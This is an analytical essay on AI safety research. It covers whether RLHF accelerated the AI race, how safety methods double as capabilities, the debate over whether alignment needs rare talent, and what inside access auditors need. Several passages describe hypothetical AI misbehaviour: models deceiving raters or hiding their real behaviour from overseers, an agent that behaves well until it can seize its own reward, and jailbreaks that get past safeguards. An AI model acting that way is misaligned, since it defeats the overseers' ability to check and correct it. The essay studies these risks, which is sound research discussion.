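The gain in safety was uneven. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for respectful language, but it was no less biased on two standard tests. When a prompt asked for toxic language, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it better at following harmful instructions.

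OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, except that trainers also wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The company did not seem to expect a sensation. It presented ChatGPT as an incremental update when it demonstrated the system the day before launch, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).

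### Whether RLHF sped up the race

Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They therefore took little interest in the problems he expected to arise next, such as how to judge actions whose consequences people cannot assess. He wanted to get the simple method working so that researchers could study where it failed. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, also depend on it. In debate, AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and developers train them on the judge's decisions.

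Christiano thinks his work on RLHF sped up AI progress only slightly. He argues that imitating good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

One commenter on the post strongly disagreed, arguing that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. They compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and later cited a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to free and easy access, its chat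 format, and the public's late discovery of how good language models had become.

The two were closer in their numerical estimates than this exchange suggests. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. All of these figures are guesses.

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time over those of a model that had only learned to imitate the contractors. This counts against Christiano's claim that imitation would have worked nearly as well, although a preference rate doesn't show how much better the answers were or whether customers would have cared. OpenAI also released two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and used reinforcement learning with a reward model only for the second. Christiano thought the difference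 between them was modest, but OpenAI may have trained them on different data.

The commenter also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in early 2023. They believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but this was based on an outsider's guess, and another participant thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training poorly.

The objection succeeds only if RLHF added a lot that imitation could not, other companies were slow to adopt it, and the lost time hurt safety more than the research helped. Christiano has to show that starting early led to safety research that would otherwise have come too late. In the same discussion, another commenter argued that his defence is self-defeating, because his work achieved nothing for safety if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that most research matters because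 it makes something happen sooner, and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefit.

Christiano's answer holds only if the early start helped safety more than it helped commerce. That is plausible, because researchers could already study RLHF in its first years, when it had little commercial value. But he concedes that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3. He had expected some of them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need, so the early years were less productive than he had planned. RLHF probably made AI products considerably better, but it is unclear from the evidence whether developing it early did more good than harm.

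### Other safety work with uses for capabilities

One approach to scalable oversight is to train a model to criticise another model's answers, so that people can supervise work they cannot easily check. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo cites a study in which such critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". A safety team could use a critic to catch misbehaviour, and a capabilities team could use the same critic to remove bad examples from the training data, or to grade thousands of new answers and train the next model on the best ones. Ngo expects this second use to become important as models' answers get too hard for people to grade unaided.

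Interpretability researchers can also improve performance by changing what happens inside a model. As a network processes an input, its units produce numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers find a pattern of activations associated with a trait, such as honesty, and add that pattern while the model runs. Adding a pattern associated with careful reasoning could make the same model better at mathematics. Interpretability can also help designers improve a network, for example by revealing why it loses track of long documents.

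Related work on eliciting latent knowledge aims to make a model report information that it holds but does not state, which would help overseers detect deception. Ngo adds that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, may contain knowledge about protein folding that researchers cannot yet use. These uses of interpretability and latent knowledge are mostly predictions, whereas companies have already built products with RLHF.

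MIRI kept some of its mathematical work on agents secret because of a similar prediction. A theory precise enough to explain how to give a machine a safe goal might also explain how to build one that pursues goals effectively. The reader who proposed revised axes for Ngo's table compares this research to assembling a dangerous machine, in which the dangerous parts should go in last. On this view, theorists should begin with ideas that do not immediately help anyone build an agent, but the reader doubts there is still time to work in that order.

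Safety work can also lead a company to release a system sooner without making the system more capable. Suppose a company will not sell a household robot because it sometimes knocks people over. Safety researchers fix that fault, and the company then releases the robot with a rarer and more serious fault that nobody has found. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika mention the objection that safety work could create this kind of false sense of security, and reply that the field should guard against it, as other industries do.

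### What safety gains from capabilities research

Some capabilities research makes systems safer directly. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika note that pre-training makes models more accurate and better at handling unusual inputs. An agent that predicts the world better can do more, but it may also foresee and avoid harmful side effects. One that plans further ahead may take fewer irreversible actions.

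More capable models also give safety researchers better subjects to study. Until language models existed, nobody could run experiments on how they mislead people. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022) goes further and suggests doing capabilities research early, while limited computing power and knowledge keep progress slow, so that safety researchers have longer to study the kind of system that will eventually become dangerous.

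A commenter on that essay illustrated the choice with invented numbers. In one case, safety researchers have ten years before dangerous AI arrives, but the relevant kind of system exists only in the last two. In the other, they have six years and it exists throughout. The second case is better only if researchers can do little without such a system to study. Another commenter doubted that early capabilities research would make progress more gradual. If it only brought dangerous AI closer, safety researchers would lose time and gain nothing.

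Commenters also disputed how much capabilities research teaches anyone. One compared AI experiments to testing a new engine. The test shows whether the engine runs better or worse than expected, but the designer has to put sensors inside to learn why. The author replied that people need an engine before they can put sensors in it. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that safety researchers benefit from new models only if they can examine them closely. The case for speeding up also weakened once capable language models existed, since one participant noted that researchers could already do a lot with them.

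Commercial demand gives capabilities teams their own reason to reduce false answers. When researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several explanations. A company that sells a question-answering system wants to prevent such answers even if it doesn't care about safety. The 2022 essay calls them "deceptive" in a sense, and argues that capabilities researchers will therefore take more interest in deception as models improve.

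However, commercial demand mainly pushes companies to fix the errors that customers notice. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it explained why false answers were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Training it to imitate trainers' answers could also mislead it, because the best answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the trainer knows. If a trainer writes down a date that the model has never learned, the model may learn to state dates confidently even when it doesn't know them. OpenAI also found that trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

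Training a model to satisfy its raters may make false answers less common, or only more convincing. More knowledge can correct errors that come from ignorance, but it does not stop deception in the stronger sense, where a model has the right answer and gives a wrong one. Capabilities teams have less commercial reason to work on this kind of deception if customers cannot detect it.

Developers still tend to have separate safety teams, but safety and capabilities research rely on the same post-training methods. The Singapore contributors reported in 2026 that developers also use AI systems to automate parts of their safety work. Better AI assistants can therefore speed up safety research, and better ways of supervising those assistants let a company give them more work. But a company could still devote nearly all its computing power to capabilities, even if it used the same tools for both.

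### Whether to withhold results

Researchers who find a safety result that would also make AI more capable have to decide whether to publish it. One reason to keep it secret is that anyone can use a published method, including developers who take few precautions. A commenter on the 2022 essay argued that private capabilities research is much less of a problem for this reason. But if a safety method is secret, outsiders cannot check it and other developers cannot adopt it.

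The safety methods that companies are most likely to adopt may also have the largest externalities. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a method with a low alignment tax because companies might not use one that made their models worse. RLHF was cheap and made models more useful, which gave companies good reason to adopt it but may also have sped up the AI race. A strict rule against publishing methods with commercial value would block publication of many safety methods that companies would use voluntarily.

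Such a rule would also require researchers to foresee how others will use their results, which Ngo thinks they often cannot do. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather choose safety projects that do less to advance capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* observes that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences about tasks tends to make models more capable. It suggests teaching models about lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead. Similarly, researchers who want truthful models could work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to capabilities teams.

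Christiano warns that alignment researchers who avoided everything useful might do no engineering at all, and would then have trouble putting their ideas into practice. But he does not think every improvement to RLHF is good for alignment. He wants researchers to explain which important failure their project addresses.

Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour are a harder case. Christiano favours building small examples, such as an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to seize control of its own reward. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that the most informative examples would get their abilities from the same sources as a future system, so building them would advance capabilities. Researchers could publish what the agent did and keep the training method private, but others would then find the result harder to check.

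A more talented safety researcher probably causes larger externalities. Able researchers are more likely to make major advances, which Ngo expects to have many uses. They are also more likely to find something years before anyone else would have. Christiano guessed that during his years at OpenAI he was among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. One researcher's rough guess about himself illustrates the possibility but is weak evidence for a general rule.

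The benefits to safety grow with talent too. Suppose one researcher brings a safety method forward by 24 months and a commercial technique by two months, while a less able colleague brings the method forward by six months and the technique by two weeks. The first researcher has about four times the effect on both, so if the colleague's work is worth funding, the first researcher's probably is too. Greater ability would be a disadvantage only if it increased the effect on capabilities faster than the benefit to safety. That could happen if the most able people chose problems with quick, visible results that also improve products. But a good researcher may also see the commercial uses of an idea early and choose a different project.

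The work able safety researchers do outside their safety projects may matter more. Christiano thinks the stronger argument that safety researchers did harm is about their role in training language models generally, not their work on RLHF. Gifted safety researchers are often gifted engineers, and their employers may want them to spend much of their time making the next model work.

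## Whether the hardest safety problems need a rare kind of ability

A company that moves its best safety engineer onto training its next model assumes that someone else can take over her safety work. Yudkowsky thinks almost nobody could if that work involved the hardest alignment problems. Most of his critics agree that able people do better work, but disagree with him about how rare the necessary ability is, whether successful scientists in other fields have it, and whether anyone can recognise it.

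### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI Ruin*, the list of 43 numbered points that MIRI published in 2022, Yudkowsky makes the argument in pieces. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people.) Put in order, the pieces amount to five premises and a conclusion:

1. The first attempt to align a system powerful enough to kill everyone has to work, because a failure leaves nobody to try again.
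2. Researchers get little reliable feedback beforehand, because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems that are already dangerous.
3. The field cannot tell real progress from apparent progress.
4. Good alignment work therefore needs people who notice fatal problems without prompting, and such people are rare.
5. Success in a field with quick feedback is poor evidence of that ability.

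Conclusion: funders cannot expect great alignment work from paying proven geniuses to change fields.

Yudkowsky does not think alignment is beyond human intelligence. He expects people would solve it within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice.

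He compares those missing ideas to a small change in the design of neural networks. Each neuron applies a simple function to its input, and for decades most networks used an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid. During training, an error signal travels backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by the function's slope. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so ten layers shrink the signal at least a millionfold (ignoring the effect of the weights), and the early layers learn very slowly. The ReLU function, max(*x*, 0), has a slope of 1 for every positive input and largely avoids the problem. Any student can now use a ReLU, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. If alignment is similar, people of ordinary skill could apply a good method, but finding one in time would take the rare ability.

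The premise about feedback depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. When a model predicts the wrong next word, the training data reveal the mistake and training corrects it. No similar check reveals a goal that matches the developers' wishes in every test but departs from them elsewhere. People's approval doesn't prove that a system has the right goal either, because a system can also win approval by deceiving them.

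Yudkowsky estimates that if a model started to hide its real behaviour about halfway through the sequence in which alignment problems arise, half of the problems would first appear in systems that may already be misleading their overseers. Researchers can try to produce these problems early, in the laboratory, but he thinks this helps only as far as they predict which problems will come, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work in a much stronger system.

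In most fields, people who are too optimistic learn from failure. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, one of the founding events of AI research, thought a selected group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Their successors learned from experience how hard those problems were. Yudkowsky argues that alignment researchers may never get that lesson, because the first major failure could kill them, so they need to be as pessimistic as veterans before they have the experience. He also thinks the field rewards the appearance of success, so he expects that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

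### Security mindset

Yudkowsky thinks the ability he cannot teach is probably related to security mindset, a habit that computer security specialists try to develop. An ordinary engineer checks that a door opens with its key, while someone with a security mindset asks what else would open it and whether a burglar could get in another way. In alignment, a researcher with this habit asks how a model could pass a test without having the property the test is meant to measure.

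People can learn some of this, since universities and companies train security specialists. But these specialists learn from real attacks, and they can usually repair a system after somebody breaks it. Yudkowsky wants people who can find the flaw in their own plan before any attack happens. He also wants them to refuse to play the expected role of a hopeful young scientist, and to be able to work in a field that has no settled order.

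Eliezer Yudkowsky's test for a core alignment researcher is whether the person could have written *AGI Ruin* from scratch, unprompted. Reading it and agreeing is not enough. In 2022, after years of trying to find a replacement, he concluded that he was still the only person who could have written it.

This test is a weak measure of ability. Some people may not write such a list because they don't think it is worth writing, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that others may have had the knowledge but not the skill to write it down clearly. The test also uses his own view of the difficulties as the standard. A researcher with good reasons to think that half of them were not fatal would fail, because they would never have written the document.

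### Why proven talent might not transfer

Yudkowsky has other reasons, besides their reliance on quick feedback, for doubting that famous scientists from other fields would succeed. He argues that they chose fields where their talent would be easy to see, which suggests they did not ask where the world most needed them. If the ability is rare, most of them will also lack it. He expects that scientists offered $5 million each would not know where the real difficulties lie, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad.

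He concedes, though, that strong young talents who have done the reading have better odds than a random person. An example with invented numbers shows how much better those odds could be. Suppose that mathematical success and alignment ability both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and that core alignment work requires alignment ability four standard deviations above average. About 1 person in 32,000 is that able. Among people four standard deviations above average in mathematics, the average alignment ability is 0.5 × 4 = 2 standard deviations above the general average, and the group's own standard deviation is √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87. The required ability is therefore (4 − 2)/0.87 ≈ 2.3 group standard deviations above the group's average, and about 1 in 96 of them would have it.

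Almost all of these mathematicians would fail, as Yudkowsky expects, but each would be over 300 times as likely to succeed as a random person. At $5 million each, a funder would have to support about 96 of them per success, for a total of about $480 million. If the correlation were only 0.1, about 1 in 6,700 would succeed, at about $34 billion per success. Nobody has measured the real correlation. The funder would also have to work out which of the 96 had succeeded, and if nobody can do that, even the $480 million programme may be useless.

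Yudkowsky would have slightly more hope in a credible promise to pay large sums for good work after it is done. Funders offering such a prize wouldn't have to predict who will succeed, but they would still need a judge who can recognise success.

He thinks talent from mathematical fields could be useful in principle. He imagines a world that might survive, in which half the people who went into string theory had gone into alignment instead and made real progress. They would have started earlier and joined a field where finding flaws in one's own plans was normal. So his doubts are partly about the present field and how little time it has, and partly about the people a funder might hire.

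### The dispute over Terence Tao

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, became the standard example in arguments about recruitment. In the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat from September 2021, a reader asked Yudkowsky about "unironically" hiring Tao. Others suggested paying Tao $10 million for a year's work, or simply asking him.

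Yudkowsky answered that they would certainly pay Tao if he turned up wanting to work on the problem. But all the advisers he had consulted said that money does not persuade people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that they had already confirmed this with university professors.

Other commenters thought professors were a poor guide to someone like Tao. One pointed out that John von Neumann, among the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, took contract work for very large sums. Another asked whether anybody had approached Tao or whether people had inferred his lack of interest from his silence, which would mean little if he had barely heard of MIRI. Whatever the commenters believed about his chances of success, they could easily have found out whether he was interested by writing to him.

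In a later exchange, a supporter of recruiting Tao argued that alignment research is close to existing mathematics, theoretical computer science and physics, and that by some measures the best people in such fields may be a thousand times as productive as the average researcher. An opponent had described mathematics as exploring known territory. The supporter replied that the most famous mathematicians became famous by opening up new territory, which alignment seems to need.

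The opponent thought that a strong interest in philosophical and strategic questions might matter as much as mathematical ability, and that people who have spent their careers on pure mathematics might find it hard to change direction. Experienced alignment researchers would also have to spend time teaching the newcomer and judging the results. The supporter found it absurd that a field without an agreed approach might declare Tao unsuitable. The opponent replied that English professors can judge whether Tao writes well even though he is far better than they are at mathematics.

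The comparison with English professors is weak on the most important point, because professors can compare new writing with centuries of admired work, while alignment researchers have no agreed example of a solution to their hardest problem. The researchers could still judge whether a newcomer had understood the known difficulties.

Recruiters would also need problems for mathematicians to work on. According to one commenter, someone at MIRI had said that AI safety lacked well-defined mathematical questions. A mathematician who joined the field would first have to turn a vague worry into a mathematical problem, and someone who excels at solving hard problems may not be as good at formulating them. Yudkowsky's doubts apply more strongly to this early stage than to later work on a clearly stated conjecture.

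*What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* separates the ability to produce ideas from the ability to judge them. It treats Tao and von Neumann as extreme examples of fast, accurate reasoning, and Einstein as one of building a consistent picture of the world and noticing small contradictions in it. The essay discusses whether a motivated 20-year-old Tao who studied the field carefully, with Yudkowsky as a mentor, could learn to judge ideas well. It offers no evidence about which abilities people can learn, and its division of intelligence into these two parts is speculative. But it shifts the argument from hiring to the more useful topic of training. If good judgement is mostly a set of habits, such as looking for a counterexample to every new idea, gifted newcomers could acquire it.

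### Hassabis and an assembly of scientists

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had spoken to Tao. In *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, a DeepMind podcast episode from March 2022, he imagined that developers might stop improving AI's performance as it approached a "grey zone" near human-level generality. Researchers would then analyse the systems in detail and perhaps prove mathematical results about their limits. He wanted the world's best scientists to take part, and compared the idea to the Avengers, a team of film superheroes. He had told Tao that this was more pressing than a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. When the presenter asked whether Tao had agreed to take part, Hassabis said he hadn't quite told him the full plan.

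The interview therefore gives no evidence that Tao refused. It also describes a different proposal from hiring one mathematician immediately. Hassabis expected the experts to arrive late, when there would be an advanced system to study and, he hoped, a pause to do it in. They would have better-defined problems than Yudkowsky's recruits would have had in 2021, but less time to learn the field.

Hassabis still supported the idea in a later interview. According to the notes in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he said that a "CERN for AI", modelled on the international physics laboratory, would be the best way to make the final years of the project safer. In a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among leading AI companies. If that race continues, developers may never pause long enough for the scientists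 to do their work.

Tao has taken an interest in AI, though mainly in its effect on mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) presents his July talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He discussed the future of AI in mathematics and argued that mathematicians need to ask philosophical questions about their field's goals and values. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that such people follow their own interests, but a well-posed safety problem might still interest him.

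Yoshua Bengio is a better test of whether a leading scientist will change direction. His research helped lay the foundations of deep learning, and he now leads the technical work of LawZero, a nonprofit that develops new approaches to AI safety. In January, he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest risks, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He seems to have changed direction out of concern about the technology, and money alone might not have persuaded him. It is harder to establish whether his talent has transferred to safety research. Nobody has shown that his approach works on the most capable systems, and Yudkowsky would expect a brilliant newcomer to sound hopeful whether or not the idea was good. Bengio also came from machine learning, so his success would be weaker evidence about mathematicians than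 about people who already build AI.

### Alignment as a machine-learning problem

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in 2023 that alignment research needs people who already build AI. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the research was not on track. He thought hardly anyone was working directly on the central difficulty, which is how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. For example, a future model might propose a complicated business plan with thousands of lines of code, and the owner might want to know whether it would break any law. No human reviewer could follow the whole plan, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the model's own answer is honest.

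Aschenbrenner blamed the lack of progress on a lack of effort. He thought there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and at least 100,000 machine-learning researchers. He wrote that the effort put into alignment would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was too hard. That is a fair reply to anyone who infers from slow progress that the problem needs a genius, but an effort too small to test the problem's difficulty also gives no evidence that a larger one would succeed.

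He believed that machine-learning skill would transfer because researchers had improved deep learning mostly through experiments and intuition, often with crude tricks and little help from sophisticated theory. He expected alignment to advance the same way and doubted that abstract mathematics would solve it. He recommended first thinking about which methods might still work when people can no longer check a model's answers, and then testing those methods on existing models. His example was a technique for detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on people to label its answers as true or false.

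This answers only part of Yudkowsky's argument. If Aschenbrenner is right, success in machine learning is good evidence of alignment ability, because the two kinds of work are much alike. But machine learning gives quick feedback, and an excellent experimenter can be misled by an experiment that resembles the real problem but differs from it in an important way. Aschenbrenner accepted that trial and error might produce ambiguous evidence, leaving a company unsure whether a very powerful system was safe to release. He considered the companies' plans far too improvised, and wanted billion-dollar projects comparable to the US programme that produced COVID-19 vaccines.

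One reader objected that Aschenbrenner had assumed alignment was solvable. The reader argued that people and nations want different things, so no system could be aligned with all of them, and that the promise of a solution encourages companies to press ahead. Another reader answered that a system aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would at least avoid extinction. That reply meets the objection if alignment means getting a system to do what its developers or users intend. The objection still matters for recruiting gifted people, because if no solution exists, they would do more good by helping to slow AI development.

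Aschenbrenner wanted the best machine-learning researchers in the world to work on alignment, and noted that the members of OpenAI's small alignment team were not the company's most celebrated researchers. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks employers already know how to find the people the field needs.

### Normal science and ordinary researchers

Christiano and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought useful alignment work required less exceptional ability. In the discussion after *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a reader asked what fraction of people could do such work if they had studied the basics, found a good mentor and received funding to do it full time.

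Christiano offered rough guesses about the kind of theoretical work he was doing himself. In the long run, he expected alignment to resemble other research fields, where a few people make very large contributions and many others do valuable work that complements theirs. In the short term, he put the bar near that for a tenure-track post, the first step towards a permanent professorship, at a top university. He gave practical reasons for such a high bar. The field was trying to grow quickly without a clear idea of what it should be doing, and experienced people had little time for mentoring and discussion.

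Shah asked instead whom a charitable fund should support. He thought most people who could get into a machine-learning PhD programme at any university would qualify if they were motivated and had good mentors. So would a similar number of others, such as strong programmers less suited to academic life. But there were too few mentors, and they spent their time with the strongest candidates, so the weaker candidates had no mentors and were not worth funding at that point.

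Shah and Christiano disagree less than they seem to, because Shah described who could be useful with good supervision, while Christiano described who was worth the scarce supervision available at the time. Christiano also thought people could do valuable work independently, although fewer would enjoy it. Independent work needs more initiative and less of what a hiring committee looks for, so it might suit some people who would not make good early employees.

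Shah explained his lower bar with Thomas Kuhn's idea of normal science, which is research within an accepted framework, or paradigm. The framework determines which questions are worth asking, which methods to use and what counts as an answer. Astronomers who accepted Newton's laws, for example, could calculate the orbit of a new comet and check the result against the sky. This took skill, but they didn't have to invent a theory of gravity. Shah thought some mentors had useful ideas that normal science could develop faster. In 2022 these frameworks were mostly in the mentors' heads, so newcomers had to talk to the mentors often. He hoped people would soon be able to learn the frameworks from written material and work alone.

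Yudkowsky thinks the field has no such framework. In *AGI Ruin* he describes alignment as a set of "pre-paradigmatic" puzzles with no authority to supervise the work, and says that scientific education leaves most people unprepared for that. A mentor could teach a student to carry out a research programme well, but if the programme rests on a mistake, the student's results will not solve the problem. Shah's bar therefore applies only if the mentor has chosen a sound direction. His arrangement still requires unusual ability, mostly from the mentors, because they choose the direction.

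In late 2024, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that he had once shared the hope that alignment would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster. Much of his optimism had come from that hope, which he now called "basically dead". He compared the field to a drunk man who has lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Some paradigms had formed, but Wentworth did not think they addressed the problems that matter most.

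Researchers may avoid the hardest problems because they have been discouraged, not only because they lack ability. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* said that when MIRI, which had pioneered the mathematical theory of agents, more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. If so, some able researchers may have left hard theory because a respected group told them it was hopeless. Yudkowsky's pessimism may have had a similar effect. One reader complained that his writing leads people to keep quiet even when they think they have a solution, because they assume that only he can reason properly about the subject.

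### Which problems now give quick feedback

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that it is incredibly hard to solve a scientific problem without learning from experiments and failures, but he expects alignment researchers to learn a lot this way before the first critical attempt. If he is right, they need much less of the rare foresight that Yudkowsky describes.

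How much researchers can learn in advance varies from problem to problem:

| Question | Feedback available now | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a known jailbreak get past the safeguards? | Researchers try it and read the answer | Whether someone will find a new one |
| Did the model solve a programming task or cheat on the tests? | Reviewers can inspect the code | Whether they would notice cheating in code they cannot follow |
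| Can people supervise work they could not do themselves? | Researchers use questions whose answers experts already know | Whether the method works when no expert knows the answer |
| Would a model turn on its overseers if it could succeed? | Researchers build small imitations of the situation | Whether a stronger model would treat a real opportunity in the same way |
| Will a method work on a much more capable system? | Researchers can compare successive models | Whether the next model differs in some important respect |
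| Does a mathematical theory describe real AI agents? | Mathematicians can check the proofs | Whether the theory's assumptions fit the systems that developers build |

Researchers on the first two problems can find many of their mistakes within a single project, so success in other experimental fields should be reasonable evidence of ability. Someone testing jailbreaks still benefits from a security mindset, but she can develop it by seeing which attacks work. For the other four problems, researchers get quick feedback on a substitute for the question they care about. They can measure precisely how well non-experts supervise a model on science questions with known answers, and still not know how well the method would work on a problem that nobody has solved.

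Researchers can also mistake a good substitute for the real thing, and choosing one takes judgement that they cannot get from the experiment. Yudkowsky expects that training a model to behave well in an artificial test of rebellion will produce a superficial correction that fails in a superintelligent system. Christiano and Aschenbrenner expect more of the lessons to carry over. No existing experiment can settle this disagreement, because doing so would require the kind of system whose safety is in doubt.

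The need for rare ability also depends on how quickly AI improves. Yudkowsky thinks that capabilities may rise suddenly and that many safeguards would then fail at about the same time. He mainly compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once people developed advanced technology, they invented contraception and much else within a very short time on an evolutionary scale. This is a single case, however, and developers can inspect and retrain an AI system in ways that natural selection could not. If AI improves in smaller steps, each model gives some warning about the next, and more researchers can contribute by studying those warnings.

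The premise about feedback is therefore too strong for safety research as a whole, but it is still plausible for problems that might arise only in systems able to overpower their developers.

### Recognising good work

In mathematics, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If alignment worked like this, a few exceptional people could produce solutions and a much larger group could check them. Funders could then reward good work even if they could not do it themselves.

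Part of alignment does work like this. When a researcher claims that a method always prevents some kind of misbehaviour, one clear counterexample refutes the claim, and someone who could never have invented the method may be able to find one. But a long search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. Reviewers are therefore better at rejecting bad proposals than at confirming good ones, which makes Yudkowsky's claim that the field cannot recognise progress more plausible for good proposals than for bad ones.

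*What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people have enough power to suggest ideas and that "the verifier is broken". The quotation is from memory of a podcast, so the wording may not be exact, but the view matches *AGI Ruin*. If this view is right, adding gifted people who produce more proposals would help little, because reviewers could not tell which ones work.

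The reactions to Wentworth's essay give some support to this view. He thought most alignment research was aimed at the wrong problems. One commenter replied that all the alignment organisations he knew well did work that looked useful for the central problem, and that their staff were intelligent and would want to know if it wasn't. An organiser of a conference that Wentworth had praised also disagreed, and considered interpretability and research on debate important. These people knew the field well and still disagreed about whether most of it was worthwhile. Mature sciences have such disputes too, but their researchers usually agree on many past successes.

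Some of this disagreement may come from different aims. A participant in another discussion compared Yudkowsky to someone who wants to cure ageing and finds that the newcomers who say they agree with him are proposing treatments for cancer. A good cancer treatment is a success, but he may be right that it does not address ageing. Similarly, two reviewers can agree on what a paper achieved and disagree about whether it helps to align a superintelligence.

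Other sciences have also been slow to recognise good ideas. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026, notes that confirming a correct theory can take decades or millennia, and that the better theory may at first predict less well. Copernicus rightly put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but he assumed the orbits were circular, and the older Earth-centred model made better predictions. A reviewer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected his model. Kepler, who later found that the orbits are ellipses, built on it anyway. Some scientists can evidently recognise a promising idea before the evidence is in, which counts against the view that talent in established fields depends on quick feedback. But we remember Kepler because he was right, and have forgotten many people who were just as confident in ideas that failed. Astronomers also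 had time to wait for better observations.

The great theorists also relied on other people's judgement. Another commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* noted that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, and that the mathematician Marcel Grossmann helped Einstein with general relativity. Some of those letters were personal, but the example suggests that a researcher with a rare ability to produce ideas can get some of the necessary checking from people who may lack that ability.

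If only people with the rare ability can recognise it, outsiders cannot check who has it, or whether Yudkowsky is right about himself and the field. Forecasts would partly solve this. A researcher who claims to notice problems early could forecast which failures will appear in the next generation of models and which popular safeguards will break, and others could compare the forecasts with what happens. A good record would be better evidence of foresight than a prize in mathematics, although it would cover only problems that appear before AI becomes too dangerous to test.

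## Whether safety researchers must know how the systems work inside

A gifted researcher outside a frontier developer may only be able to send a model questions and read its answers, while a less gifted one inside can inspect the model's activations, read the training code and ask the engineer who wrote it. If safety work depends on this access, it may matter more than ability, and some of the talent outside the companies is wasted.

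### Three kinds of inside knowledge

Inside knowledge can mean knowledge of the model's computation, its training or the company's production systems. Researchers learn about the computation by studying the model's weights and activations. Knowledge of training covers the data, the rewards and the code. Production systems include the software that delivers the model to customers and the filters around it. People often have one kind of knowledge without the others. For example, someone who downloads an open model can examine every weight and still know little about the training data. An engineer who maintains a chatbot's filters may never study the model's activations.

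*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the kinds of access an outside auditor might have. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change in any weight or activation would alter the output) and permission to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about development and deployment, including source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

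Different safety tasks need different kinds. The first five rows below follow that classification:

| Safety task | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Write jailbreaks by hand and try them | The model's outputs |
| Search for jailbreaks automatically with gradients | The model's internals |
| Find out whether further training brings out a hidden dangerous ability | Permission to train the model |
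| Work out which internal patterns produce a behaviour | Weights and activations |
| Trace a bias to its source in the data | Training data and documentation |
| Judge whether training rewards deception | Records of rewards, and copies of the model from several stages of training |
| Add a safeguard without making the product worse | Production code and the company's internal tests |

### The case for white-box access

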